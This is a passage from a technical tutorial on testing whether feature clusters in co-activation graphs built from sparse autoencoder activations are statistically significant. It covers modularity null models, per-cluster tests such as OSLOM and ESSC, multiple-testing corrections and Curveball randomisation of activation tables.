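A random graph with 1,000 nodes can be partitioned with a modularity (Q) of about 0.59 if its average degree is 4, and about 0.32 if its average degree is 10. Modularity also fell with density in random graphs with large hubs. Pruning a co-activation graph more heavily should therefore raise Q even if the features are unrelated, so no fixed cut-off for Q can separate real communities from chance.

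### Rerunning the search on every random graph

The remedy is to compare the best partition of the real graph with the best partitions of random graphs. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) describes the test in this form for the configuration model:

1. Search for the partition of the real graph with the highest Q, and record the score.
2. Generate R random graphs with the same degrees, for example by double-edge swaps.
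3. Run the same search on each random graph and record its highest Q.
4. Compare the real score with the R random ones.

The eight-node graph is small enough to test by exact counting. There are 15,740 simple graphs in which every node has the same degree as in the original. In 20 of them, the nodes form two fully linked groups of four with one edge between them, though the groups have different members in each graph. None of the others has a partition that scores 0.42 or more. The p-value is therefore 20/15,740, or about 0.0013.

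Suppose the researcher skips the third step and instead scores the original partition on each random graph. Only one of the 15,740 graphs, the original itself, has those particular groups. The p-value would then be 0.00006, which is 20 times too small.

The error is far worse in larger graphs. In the 200-node example, any division into seven groups chosen in advance has about 57 edges inside its groups, with a standard deviation of 7, while the best division has about 252. Without a new search on each random graph, the best division would get a z-score of about 28, even though the graph it came from is random. The search picks the best of an enormous number of partitions, so the comparison is fair only if the same search is run on each random graph.

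The search for the best partition must also be equally thorough on the real and random graphs. Finding the highest Q exactly takes too long on graphs beyond moderate size, so researchers use approximate methods. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own group and keeps moving nodes and merging groups as long as Q rises. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) reports that such methods rarely find the best partition. If a researcher keeps the best of 100 runs on the real graph but makes only one run on each random graph, part of the difference in Q will come from the extra runs.

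### From scores to p-values

The comparison in the fourth step can yield a z-score or a p-value. For the p-value, the researcher counts the number b of random graphs that score at least as high as the real one, and calculates

p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

The 1 added to both b and R counts the real graph. Under the null hypothesis, the real graph is one more random graph, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all R + 1 graphs. The chance that it ranks at least as high as it did is (b + 1)/(R + 1). The p-value can therefore never be lower than 1/(R + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 random graphs. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact only under certain conditions, including that no random version repeats another or the original. A large graph has so many possible rewirings that repeats are unlikely once the swaps have scrambled it thoroughly.

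Many researchers use b/R instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives too common. With 20 random datasets and a cut-off of 0.05, a test based on b/R rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5% of the time. The problem becomes serious when researchers run many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random permutations, about 30 genes would receive a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

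The floor on the p-value determines how many random graphs a study needs. Suppose a researcher tests one co-activation graph for each of a model's 32 layers and divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by 32 to allow for the number of tests. No layer can pass unless the researcher generates at least 639 random graphs for it.

In *Network-based drug repurposing for MYH9-related nephritis*, Ali, Gili and Caldarelli (2026) used only 50 random graphs per test. They built six graphs of 5,000 drug-like compounds, each linking compounds that are similar in one respect, such as chemical structure or molecular weight. For chemical structure, Q was 0.910, while the random graphs averaged 0.350 with a standard deviation of 0.001. They reported an empirical p-value of 0 for all six graphs, but a test with 50 random graphs cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02.

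The z-score for chemical structure is 560, so the small number of random graphs hardly matters here. But the test becomes very sensitive in large graphs. By the same figures, a graph with a Q of 0.355 would have a z-score of 5, although its best partition would be barely better than those of the random graphs. Researchers should therefore report the difference in Q as well as the z-score. Converting the z-score into a p-value with the normal distribution is also risky because, as *Community detection in networks* (2016) explains, the highest Q of a random graph does not follow that distribution.

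### The resolution limit

Modularity can miss small communities even when they are obvious. *Community detection in networks* illustrates this with 16 fully linked groups, which can be arranged in a ring with one edge between neighbours. If each group has four nodes, the graph has 112 edges. Treating each group as its own community gives a modularity Q of 96/112 − 1/16 = 89/112. Merging neighbouring groups into eight pairs gives 104/112 − 1/8 = 90/112. The merged partition scores higher, so even a search that finds the highest possible Q would fail to separate the groups.

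Merging two groups with total degrees d₁ and d₂ raises Q whenever they share more than d₁d₂/2m edges, the number expected under the configuration model. In the ring, each group has a total degree of 14, so the expected number is 14²/224 = 0.875, and a single edge is enough to merge two groups. In a ring of 12 groups, the expected number would be 1.17, and the groups would stay separate. Whether two groups merge therefore depends on the size of the rest of the graph. Peixoto (2021) notes in a critique of modularity that one edge can be enough to merge two groups when each has a total degree below about √(2m).

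This limit matters for co-activation graphs. In the earlier example of 16,384 features with an average degree of 164, two groups of 30 features with average degree each have a total degree of 4,920, so the model predicts 9 edges between them. If 10 of the 900 possible pairs between the groups have edges, merging the groups raises Q, even if all 435 pairs within each group have edges.

Researchers often adjust the size of the communities with a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies the expected share:

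Q(γ) = Σ [ l/m − γ(d/2m)² ]

A higher γ penalises large groups more. In the ring of 16, a γ slightly above 8/7 keeps the groups separate. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* (2006) interprets γ as a density threshold. If the null model gives every pair of nodes the same edge probability p, the density of edges must be at least γp within communities and at most γp between them. The paper tests this on a graph of four large communities, each made of four smaller ones. The search found the four large communities with γ = 1 and the 16 small ones with γ = 2.2.

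Each value of γ needs its own set of random scores. For any partition, Q(γ) falls as γ rises, so the highest Q(γ) cannot rise with γ. The partition into two groups of four scores 0.67 at γ = 0.5 and 0.17 at γ = 1.5. At γ = 0.5, every graph's highest score is at least 0.5, because putting all nodes in one group scores 0.5. If a researcher compared such a score with the random average of 0.350 that Ali and colleagues found for chemical structure, any graph would appear to have communities. A researcher who tries several values of γ and keeps the one with the most impressive result must repeat that selection for each random graph.

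Another remedy is to replace modularity with a score that has no resolution limit. Avellone, Bartesaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Null-adjusted persistence function for high-resolution community detection*, propose taking the share of a group's total degree that goes to its own members and subtracting the share expected under the configuration model. In the notation above, a group's score is

2l/d − d/2m

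The score of a partition is the sum of its groups' scores. For the ring of 16, this gives 12.7 when the groups are separate and 6.4 when they are merged in pairs. The new score changes which communities the search finds, but the result still needs to be compared with random graphs, because maximizing the score can fit chance fluctuations, just as maximizing modularity can.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

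A graph can have many partitions with almost the same modularity that are "poorly correlated with each other", according to *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014). Two runs of the same algorithm on one co-activation graph might therefore return quite different groups of features. The p-value applies to the best modularity score, and all these partitions score nearly as high, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

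*Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* suggests running the search from many random starting points and counting how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same community, to see how far the partitions agree. Some nodes may always stay together, while others move between communities. Computing the same counts for the random graphs shows how much agreement the search would produce by chance.

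### Peixoto's objection

Peixoto's more fundamental criticism is that a graph scoring higher than the random ones probably did not come from the null model, but this does not establish that its communities are real. His example is a random graph with a fully linked group of six nodes added to it. The added group made the graph's best modularity significantly high (p = 0.002), but the best partition also contained seven spurious communities.

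The test gives one p-value for the whole partition, so it cannot distinguish the added group from the others. *Statistical significance of communities in networks* (Lancichinetti, Radicchi and Ramasco, 2009) raises the same problem and proposes a test for single clusters, which the next section explains.

In other cases, none of the communities need be real. In the molecular-weight graph of Ali and colleagues, each compound has edges to those closest to it in weight. The compounds therefore lie along a line, and most edges are short. This graph had a Q of 0.985, the highest of the six, compared with 0.366 for the random graphs. Another formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives the highest modularity of a perfectly regular line of n nodes, each with edges to its z nearest neighbours on either side:

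Q ≈ 1 − √( 2(z + 1)/n )

With 5,000 nodes and z = 3, which gives roughly as many edges as the molecular-weight graph has, Q is 0.96. Such a line has no communities, since every part of it looks the same. It scores highly because a search can cut it into long segments with few edges between them. The high modularity therefore does not show whether the real compounds have gaps in their weights. Features that vary gradually along some dimension, such as position in a sentence, could produce a similar result in a co-activation graph.

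Peixoto recommends instead fitting a stochastic block model, a random graph model in which every node belongs to a group and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. A degree-corrected version also lets nodes in the same group have different degrees. The researcher chooses the groups that give the shortest total description of the data, which is the information needed to specify the model plus the information needed to specify the graph given the model. Extra groups lengthen the description of the model, so they are worth adding only if they shorten the description of the graph by more. In a random graph they usually do not, and the method returns a single group. In Peixoto's example, the method therefore leaves the random part of the graph undivided.

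A block model can describe a network well using groups that are not clusters of co-active features. Vu-Le, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection*, fitted five versions of the model to 74 real networks. On average, between 62.5% and 76.1% of the groups were internally disconnected, meaning that some members had no path to others without leaving the group. This can happen because the model groups nodes with similar patterns of edges, whether or not they have edges to each other. Vu-Le and colleagues then split the groups wherever only a few edges held them together. On artificial networks with known communities, this improved accuracy when the communities were dense but could reduce it when many nodes belonged to large, sparse ones.

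A block model may also fail to fit the data. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Testing Stochastic Block Models Based on Maximum Sampling Entry-Wise Deviations*. They compare the observed number of edges between each node and each group with the number the fitted model predicts, then combine these deviations over random samples of nodes and take the largest result. If it is too large to be chance, the model needs more groups or different ones.

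### Stricter null models

In *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble*, Arthur (2026) defends hypothesis tests against Peixoto's criticism but agrees that researchers should avoid standard modularity maximisation. Arthur's test still repeats the search on every random graph, but uses a different score. For each pair of groups, and within each group, it subtracts the expected number of edges from the observed number and divides by the standard deviation under the null model. Nodes may also remain unassigned. When Arthur repeated Peixoto's example with a search for one community among unassigned nodes, the search found the added group and left the other nodes unassigned.

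The two approaches can give different results. One example is a network of friendships in a karate club, recorded shortly before the club split. The degree-corrected block model that gives the shortest description of this network has no communities. Arthur tested whether the network divides into two groups more strongly than its degrees would explain, and none of 1,000 random graphs divided as strongly. Both results can be correct because fitting the block model selects the shortest description of the network, while Arthur's test compares one kind of structure with one null model.

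The test can also fail to detect communities that exist. Arthur generated graphs with three communities of 20 nodes each, connecting each pair of nodes in the same community with probability 0.8. When the probability for pairs in different communities rose above about 0.5, the communities were no longer significant, although the graphs still contained them. This agrees with a theoretical limit on how weak communities can be and still be detected.

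Like the Chung-Lu model, Arthur's null models keep the chosen properties only on average, which physicists call the canonical ensemble. To match the degrees, each node i receives a number λᵢ, and the probability of an edge between nodes i and j is

Pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^−(λᵢ + λⱼ))

The numbers are chosen so that each node's expected degree equals its observed degree. Unlike kᵢkⱼ/2m, this probability cannot exceed one. In the eight-node example, the two nodes of degree 4 have an edge in 70% of the 15,740 possible graphs. Arthur's formula gives 71%, and kᵢkⱼ/2m gives 62%.

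One of Arthur's null models uses the same method to preserve the graph's broad pattern as well as its degrees. The leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, the table showing which nodes are connected by edges, describe this pattern. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and nodes in the same community tend to receive similar numbers. The more eigenvectors the null model preserves, the more closely its random graphs resemble the original.

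Arthur tested this on graphs of 100 nodes with five planted communities of equal size. The communities were significant when the null model preserved one, two or three eigenvectors. They were not significant when it preserved four or five, because the random graphs then also contained five obvious clusters. A null result from such a test means that the preserved properties already account for the communities, not that the graph has none.

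The choice of null model therefore depends on which explanations the researcher wants to rule out. Another of Arthur's null models preserves the number of edges at each distance between nodes. Under this model, two planted communities were significant when they overlapped in space, but not when they occupied separate regions, where distance alone predicted the clusters. Arthur also cites a network whose communities matched geographic regions under the configuration model, but language groups under a null model that allowed for distance.

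For attention heads, the number of layers between two heads could replace distance, as an alternative to swaps that preserve the edges between layers. Arthur's method takes computing time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, and its current version is practical for roughly 100 to 1,000 nodes. That is enough for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B but far too few for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

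## Testing one cluster at a time

Researchers usually want to know about a particular group of features, such as one that responds to countries. A partition that is significant as a whole can contain both real and spurious clusters, as in Peixoto's example, so each cluster needs its own test. Lancichinetti and colleagues found the same mixture in a real network. They divided a roundworm's metabolic network into eight clusters by maximising modularity, then tested each cluster separately. Only three were significant with the more sensitive of their two tests.

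### One node's links into a cluster

Most tests of this kind start from a single node. Suppose the node has k links, the cluster's members have a total degree of d, and the graph has m edges. In the configuration model, each of the node's links ends in the cluster with probability of about p = d/2m. The node therefore expects kp links into the cluster, and the chance of at least x is approximately the binomial sum

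P(x or more) = Σ (k choose j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j from x to k

Wilson and colleagues prove that this approximation becomes exact as the graph grows, provided that the node's own degree stays fixed.

In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each of degree 10, a cluster of 50 nodes has 500 of the 10,000 edge ends, so p is 0.05 and an outside node would have an average of 0.5 links into the cluster by chance. The probability that a given outside node has five or more is about 6 in 100,000. This figure overstates the evidence that such a node belongs to the cluster, because a clustering algorithm can choose among all 950 outside nodes and will pick the one with the most links.

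| Links into the cluster | Chance for one outside node | Chance that at least one of 950 has this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 or more | 0.10% | 62% |
| 5 or more | 0.006% | 6% |
| 6 or more | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

The last column treats the outside nodes as independent, which is nearly true in a large sparse graph. It shows that five links are only borderline evidence once we account for the search. The algorithm chose all 50 members this way, not just the last one.

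The result also depends on which edges the null model scrambles. Wilson and colleagues scramble all of them, while Lancichinetti and colleagues keep the edges inside the cluster fixed and scramble the rest. If the cluster has 150 internal edges, fixing them takes up 300 of its 500 edge ends and leaves 200 for links to outside nodes. An outside node's expected number of links to the cluster then falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and the probability of four or more falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 100,000.

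Both versions allow several links between the same two nodes, which can make a hub's links to a cluster look insignificant. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 16,384 features with an average degree of 164, a cluster has 30 features with 1,640 neighbours each. Under these versions, an outside feature with 5,000 neighbours would have about 92 links into the cluster by chance, but in the real graph it can have at most 30. The test can therefore never find it significant, even if it is linked to every member. Lancichinetti and colleagues report that multiple links make no noticeable difference as long as no node has a sizeable share of all the links. For other graphs, they suggest a different distribution, which is harder to compute.

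### The weakest member

Lancichinetti and colleagues correct for the search by testing the cluster's weakest member. In a random graph, a search picks the nodes best connected to the cluster, so the weakest member should be only slightly better connected than the best outsider. In a real cluster, even the weakest member should be clearly better connected than any outsider.

For each node, let r be the probability that a random node of the same degree has at least as many links into the cluster. The weakest member is the one with the highest r. If the graph has N nodes and the cluster has n, the weakest member and the outsiders together make N − n + 1 nodes. In a random graph, their values of r should be spread evenly between r₂, the value of the second-weakest member, and 1. The C-score is the probability that the lowest of them is no higher than the weakest member's value, r₁:

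C = 1 − [ (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₂) ]^(N − n + 1)

In the example, N − n + 1 is 951. If r₁ is 6 in 100,000 and r₂ is 1 in 100,000, the C-score is 4.6%, just below the usual cut-off of 5%. If the weakest member has only four links, r₁ is about 0.001 and the C-score is 62%. One misplaced node can therefore make a good cluster of 50 fail the test.

The B-score is less strict. Calculating it involves moving the weakest members one at a time into a border group and, at each step, finding the probability that a random graph would give the border group a total r as low as the observed one. The B-score is the lowest of these probabilities. The two groups that the karate club split into had C-scores of 0.96 and 0.99, but B-scores of 0.005 and 0.004.

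A cluster can fail these tests and still correspond to something real. Lancichinetti and colleagues tested the 12 official conferences of American college football, using a graph of which teams had played each other. Eight were highly significant by both scores, but the other four were not significant by either.

They also tested a planted group of 32 nodes in a graph of 128, with an average degree of 16. The group stopped being significant when its members each had about eight links inside the group and eight outside. At that point, two members were still about three times as likely to be linked as a member and an outsider. But modularity maximisation found equally dense groups of 32 in random graphs, so the planted group's density was no longer evidence that it was real.

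### Building clusters from the node test

The same test can also be used to find clusters. Lancichinetti, Radicchi and colleagues (2010), in *Finding statistically significant communities in networks*, introduced a program for this called OSLOM. It grows each cluster from a randomly chosen node and a few neighbours, or starts from a cluster that another algorithm has found:

1. Compute r for every outside node with a link into the cluster, and rank these nodes from lowest to highest.
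2. Test whether the best value is lower than the best of N − n random values should be. If it isn't, test the second-best value against the second-best of N − n random values, and so on.
3. If the test succeeds at the q-th node, add the best q nodes to the cluster.
4. Take out the weakest member and test it as if it were an outsider. If it fails, leave it out and test the next-weakest. Stop when a member passes.

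The second step can detect groups of nodes that are not remarkable individually. In the example, about 11 of the 950 outside nodes should have three or more links into the cluster by chance. If 25 do, no single node stands out, but the probability of so many is only about 2 in 10,000. OSLOM applies a further correction for trying many values of q. By default, a result counts as significant if its corrected probability is below 0.1.

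Link counts are whole numbers, so many nodes would have identical values of r. OSLOM therefore draws each value at random between the probability for the observed number of links and the probability for one more. Lancichinetti and colleagues warn that using the midpoint instead could produce significant clusters in random graphs. Because the draws vary, the program repeats the analysis and keeps a cluster only if more than half of the runs return one. To stay in the cluster, a node must also appear in more than half of those runs.

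OSLOM can also use edge weights, but its null model assumes that they follow an exponential distribution. That assumption is doubtful for Jaccard similarities or correlations, which cannot exceed 1 and whose low values have usually been removed by pruning.

Wilson and colleagues use the binomial test in a simpler algorithm, Extraction of Statistically Significant Communities (ESSC). It starts with the node of highest degree and all its neighbours, and computes a p-value for every node in the graph, whether inside or outside this set. It then selects nodes by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

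k-th lowest p-value ≤ (k/N) × 0.05

The k nodes with the lowest p-values form the new set. ESSC repeats this until the set stops changing, then starts again from the highest-degree node not yet in a cluster. It ends when a search returns an empty set.

The threshold depends on how many nodes pass. With 1,000 nodes, if only one passes, it needs a p-value below 0.00005, which takes six links in the example. If 50 pass, the threshold is 0.0025 and four links are enough. For a set chosen in advance, this procedure keeps the expected share of false members at or below 5%. ESSC chooses the set using the same edges it tests, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

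Wilson and colleagues ran ESSC on 600 random graphs of 1,000 nodes, half with fixed degrees and half with equal edge probabilities, and it found no clusters in any of them. It could also find a single planted cluster containing 4% of a graph's 2,000 nodes when edges within the cluster were ten times as likely as elsewhere.

### A p-value for a set chosen in advance

He, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Communities*, test the cluster as a whole instead of its individual members. They derive an upper limit on the probability that a given set of nodes has at least as many internal edges in the configuration model as in the real graph. For a set with total degree d and l internal edges, in a graph with m edges, the limit is

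p ≤ (d choose 2l) × (m choose l) / (2m choose 2l)

For one of the two groups of four nodes in the previous section, d = 13, l = 6 and m = 13, which gives 0.0023. In this case, that is the exact probability under random stub pairing. It is much higher than the 1 in 15,740 found by counting simple graphs, because over 99% of the pairings that give the group six internal edges contain self-loops or multi-edges.

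The formula is fast and needs no random graphs, but it applies only to a set chosen in advance. The best division of the earlier 200-node random graph has seven groups with about 36 internal edges each. A typical group has 114 of the 800 edge ends, so the formula gives it a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, even though the graph is random. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose 29 of the 200 nodes, so some sets with p-values this small are bound to exist.

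He and colleagues also use the formula to search for clusters. Their algorithm adds or removes whichever node lowers the limit most, and in their experiments it reported the final set if the limit was below 0.01. It recovered known communities about as well as OSLOM and ESSC. But because the search picks nodes to lower the limit, the final value is not a valid p-value for the cluster. The formula is better suited to groups defined without looking at the graph, such as all features whose text descriptions mention a country.

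### How the tests perform on random graphs

A more direct way to account for the search is to repeat it on random graphs, as in the modularity test, and compare individual clusters. *A generalised significance test for individual communities in networks* (Kojaku and Masuda, 2018) does this with 500 random graphs, comparing each real cluster's contribution to modularity with those of random clusters of similar size. Size matters because large clusters in random graphs often contribute more than small real ones. Few random clusters are exactly the same size as a given real cluster, so the method, called the (q, s)-test, estimates a smooth distribution from all the random clusters.

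*Computing the statistical significance of optimized communities in networks* (Palowitch, 2019) proposes a faster score, Fast Optimized Community Significance (FOCS). Like the C-score, it compares the weakest member with the outsiders. It then removes that member and repeats the comparison until a quarter of the cluster is gone, and keeps the lowest score. The B-score assumes that the search found the best possible cluster, whereas FOCS assumes that it usually did not. On a network of 7,301 chess players, FOCS took about 5 seconds, the B-score took 20 minutes, and the (q, s)-test took 6 minutes on 24 processor cores.

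To compare false positives, Palowitch generated 1,000 graphs of 100 nodes from the configuration model. He ran the Louvain algorithm on each, picked one resulting cluster at random, and scored it with all three methods. None of these clusters was real, so a test with a cut-off of 0.05 should have passed about 5% of them. The (q, s)-test passed too many, while FOCS and the B-score passed fewer than 5%.

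The failure of the (q, s)-test is surprising because it is the only one of the three tests that repeats the search on random graphs. Palowitch suspects that the smoothing step is to blame. Kojaku and Masuda had reported that their test gives correct p-values for clusters in random graphs, so the problem may depend on the type of graph. A researcher can check this for a given co-activation graph by rewiring it, clustering the rewired versions and counting how many clusters pass the test.

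The tests also disagree on real networks. Palowitch ran the Louvain algorithm on 11 of them and recorded the share of clusters that each test found significant. Four of the networks show how large the differences can be:

| Network | Clusters | FOCS | B-score | (q, s)-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins seen together | 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Links between political blogs | 7 | 29% | 57% | 0% |
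| Co-authors in astrophysics | 184 | 99% | 86% | 14% |
| Internet routing | 39 | 5% | 18% | 69% |

Nobody knows which of these clusters are real, so a higher share is not necessarily better. In the blog network, the two clusters that passed FOCS were the large liberal and conservative ones. The shares differ so much between tests that calling a cluster of features significant means little unless the researcher names the test.

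### Thousands of clusters

A large dictionary of features may yield thousands of clusters. If a researcher tests 2,000 clusters at a cut-off of 0.05, about 100 will pass even if none is real and every p-value is correct. This problem is separate from the search for members within each cluster and needs its own correction.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.000025 for 2,000 clusters. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Kojaku and Masuda use the Šidák correction, which gives almost the same cut-off. A simulation with one comparison per random graph would need at least 39,999 graphs to produce a p-value that small. Formula-based scores such as FOCS avoid this simulation, but they depend on approximations that may be inaccurate for very small probabilities.

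The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the clusters that pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for clusters, as ESSC does for nodes. If 400 of the 2,000 clusters pass, the cut-off is 400/2,000 × 0.05 = 0.01, and about 20 of the 400 may be false. That error rate is acceptable for a catalogue of candidates that researchers will test further, for example by switching the features off. The method is less suitable when a paper's argument depends on one cluster, because the 5% applies to the whole list and the clusters nearest the cut-off are more likely to be false.

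Near-duplicates can distort the false discovery rate. If a method returns ten slightly different versions of one strong cluster, all ten pass, which relaxes the cut-off for weaker clusters. The researcher should therefore merge near-duplicates before applying the correction. One rule, used by He and colleagues, is to merge two clusters when they share more than 70% of the smaller one's members.

Published studies differ in how they account for testing many clusters. *Multiomic network analysis reveals conserved and subtype-specific cooperative microRNA regulators* (2026), a study of breast cancer, used the (q, s)-test with 1,000 random graphs and counted every community with a p-value below 0.05 as significant. *NetDI*, a study of brain activity during speech, applied a Bonferroni correction to Louvain communities but obtained its p-values by shuffling the community labels among the nodes.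 Shuffling labels does not repeat Louvain's search for clusters, so the clusters it finds would usually pass even in a random graph, and the Bonferroni correction does little to prevent that.

### Overlapping clusters and unassigned features

Assigning each feature to a single cluster is often unrealistic. A feature for the word "mercury" might belong with features for planets and with features for metals. OSLOM and ESSC test each cluster separately, so a feature can belong to several clusters or to none.

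Lancichinetti and colleagues applied OSLOM to a network of 7,207 words, with edges between words that people associate with each other. OSLOM placed the word "bright" in three clusters, centred on "color", "shine" and "smart". It left 39.5% of the words out of all clusters, and the rest were in 1.35 clusters on average.

Leaving nodes unassigned also keeps unrelated nodes out of the real clusters. Lancichinetti and colleagues added randomly connected nodes to a graph of 1,000 nodes with known communities. OSLOM kept the added nodes separate from the communities until there were about 300. The two other algorithms they tested mixed the added nodes into the communities even when there were only a few.

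An unassigned feature may still be related to others, because the tests have little power for nodes with few edges. In the example of 1,000 nodes, a node with one edge could not get a p-value below 0.05 for the cluster of 50, even if that edge went to a member. When Wilson and colleagues ran ESSC on a network of Facebook friendships among 762 students, it left 30% of the students unassigned. These students had 16 friends on average, and the others had 56. Rare features often have few edges in a co-activation graph after pruning, so they may remain unassigned for the same reason.

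The share of unassigned nodes can also change abruptly with the cut-off. In the blog network, ESSC left 29% of the blogs unassigned at a cut-off of 0.07, 1% at 0.08 and 26% at 0.09. A researcher should therefore try several cut-offs before treating an unassigned feature as unrelated to the rest, although Wilson and colleagues conclude that their results are generally not sensitive to the choice.

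## Randomising the activations instead of the graph

The tests described so far take the co-activation graph as given and scramble its edges. But the edges come from the activation table in groups. A single token with 41 active features links all 820 pairs of them at once, which creates 10,660 triangles. Every token therefore leaves a fully linked patch in the graph, even if the features fire independently. Double-edge swaps break up these patches, so the observed graph looks more clustered than the scrambled ones simply because of how it was built.

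### Clusters among unrelated features

Suppose an SAE activates 41 of its 16,384 features at random on each of 100 tokens, and a researcher links any two features that fire together at least once. The graph has about 82,000 edges among 3,600 features. If the researcher groups the features by token, choosing one token at random for any feature that fires on several, the modularity is about 0.77. The formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives only about 0.12 for the best partition of a random graph with as many nodes and edges. The researcher's graph would easily pass the test against rewired graphs, even though the features were activated at random.

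The patches overlap more in a longer text. With 10,000 such tokens, about 10% of the pairs of features that share a neighbour are connected themselves, compared with 6% after rewiring. The difference is modest, but in a graph of 8 million edges it amounts to thousands of standard deviations. Pruning does not reliably remove the patches. Two features that each fire three times, once on the same token, have a Jaccard similarity of 0.2, so one unusual token can still link a group of rare features after pruning.

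Network scientists call a graph of this kind a projection. The activation table is equivalent to a bipartite graph, which has two sets of nodes and edges only between the sets. Here the sets are tokens and features, and an edge means the feature is active on the token. Projecting the table onto the features means linking features that share tokens. Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, note that projections are often almost complete. In their trade data, 93% to 95% of country pairs were linked because they exported at least one product in common. They also warn that a single node linked to every node in the other set is enough to create a spurious cluster.

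Null models that ignore the table can also err in the opposite direction. In *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections*, Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021) tested the edges of a projection one by one against two such models, one of which keeps every node's strength on average. No edge was significant under either model, even with very lenient cut-offs. The model that keeps strengths gives each edge weight a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Features A and B from the first section should fire together on 200 tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 12. Under the geometric distribution, the standard deviation would be about 200, so even 500 shared tokens would have a p-value of 0.08.

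### Keeping the totals of the table

The remedy is to randomise the activation table instead of rewiring the observed graph. Each random table keeps the number of active features on every token (the row totals) and the number of tokens on which every feature is active (the column totals). The researcher then builds, prunes and clusters a graph from each random table in the same way as the observed one, and compares the scores as before.

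In the 100-token example, the random tables also have 41 active features on every token, so their graphs have a modularity of about 0.77 too. The observed score is therefore about what chance would produce, which is the correct result for this example.

*Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (Neal, Cadieux and colleagues, 2023), a review covering ecology, economics, psychology and the social sciences, reports that researchers in many fields use this procedure under different names. *Network motifs and their origins* (2019) traces it to a 1979 study in which the ecologists Connor and Simberloff examined which species live on which islands. Some species colonise islands more easily than others, and some islands hold more species, so two species may share many islands without affecting each other. Similarly, two features may be active on many of the same tokens only because both features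 are common or because some tokens have many active features.

Rebuilding the graph also reproduces the side effects of pruning, but a fixed threshold can bias the comparison. If few unrelated features reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.2, the random graphs will have far fewer edges than the observed graph. Sparse random graphs have high modularity, so real clusters might appear no stronger than chance. Keeping the same number of strongest pairs in every graph avoids this.

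Keeping the row totals can also hide part of a real cluster. Suppose 30 features fire together on tokens of computer code. Those tokens have high totals partly because of this group. The random tables keep those totals, which raises the co-activation expected by chance within the group. The null model also treats tokens as interchangeable, although neighbouring tokens often activate the same features. A later section covers this problem.

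### The Curveball algorithm

The simplest way to randomise the table is with double-edge swaps, in which two tokens exchange one feature each. But a random choice of two tokens and two features rarely allows a swap. In a classic table of finches on the Galápagos islands, only about 3% of choices do, according to *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019). In a table with 41 of 16,384 features active per token, about one in 80,000 would. A program can avoid most failures by choosing only among the active entries, but each swap still moves just two of them.

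Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *A fast and unbiased procedure to randomize ecological binary matrices*, introduced a faster method called Curveball. They compare it to children trading baseball cards, where each child gives one card for each card received and nobody wants duplicates. For an activation table, a trade works as follows:

1. Pick two tokens at random.
2. Set aside the features that are active on both.
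3. Pool the features that are active on only one of the two.
4. Deal the pool back at random, giving each token as many features as it contributed.

Suppose features P, Q, R and S are active on one token and R, S and T on another. R and S stay where they are. P, Q and T form the pool, and the first token receives two of them and the second receives one. Each feature in the pool is still active on one token, so all the totals stay the same.

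One trade can move dozens of features. On a half-full table of 100 rows and 100 columns, Strona and colleagues needed about 50,000 attempted swaps to scramble the entries fully, but fewer than 200 trades. Each trade takes longer than a swap, so Curveball was about 20 times faster overall. They also checked that Curveball samples the possible tables evenly. In a small example with only five possible tables, each had a probability between 19% and 21% after five trades, whichever table they started from.

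*A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks* (Carstens, Berger and Strona, 2018) notes that the number of trades needed is not known in general. In *The Babe Ruth Algorithm*, an earlier version of the Curveball paper, the number that was enough ranged from 3 to 366 across 295 ecological tables. Cimini and colleagues made five times as many trades as the smaller dimension of the table. For 10,000 tokens and 16,384 features, that would be 50,000 trades, so each token would take part in ten on average.

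Trades can also be between features, which exchange the tokens they fire on. This suits a corpus with many more tokens than features, since there are fewer lists to shuffle. But Carstens and colleagues found that Curveball had a smaller advantage over swaps when most nodes had only one to three edges. Very rare features have similarly short lists of tokens, so each trade between them moves few tokens.

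### Formulas that replace the simulation

For a single pair of features, a researcher can often calculate the p-value without generating random tables. The bipartite configuration model keeps the row and column totals only on average. It gives every token t a number xₜ and every feature i a number yᵢ, and feature i is active on token t with probability

pₜᵢ = xₜyᵢ / (1 + xₜyᵢ)

independently of all other entries. The numbers are the solution of a set of equations that make every expected total equal to the observed one. Features i and j are both active on token t with probability pₜᵢpₜⱼ, and the expected number of co-activations is the sum of these products over all tokens.

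Because the products can differ between tokens, the number of co-activations follows a Poisson–binomial distribution, which generalises the binomial to trials with unequal probabilities. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of co-activations under this distribution. Fast algorithms can compute it exactly. Saracco and colleagues recommend this over a normal approximation, which missed about 20% of the significant edges in their trade data even with a correction for skewness.

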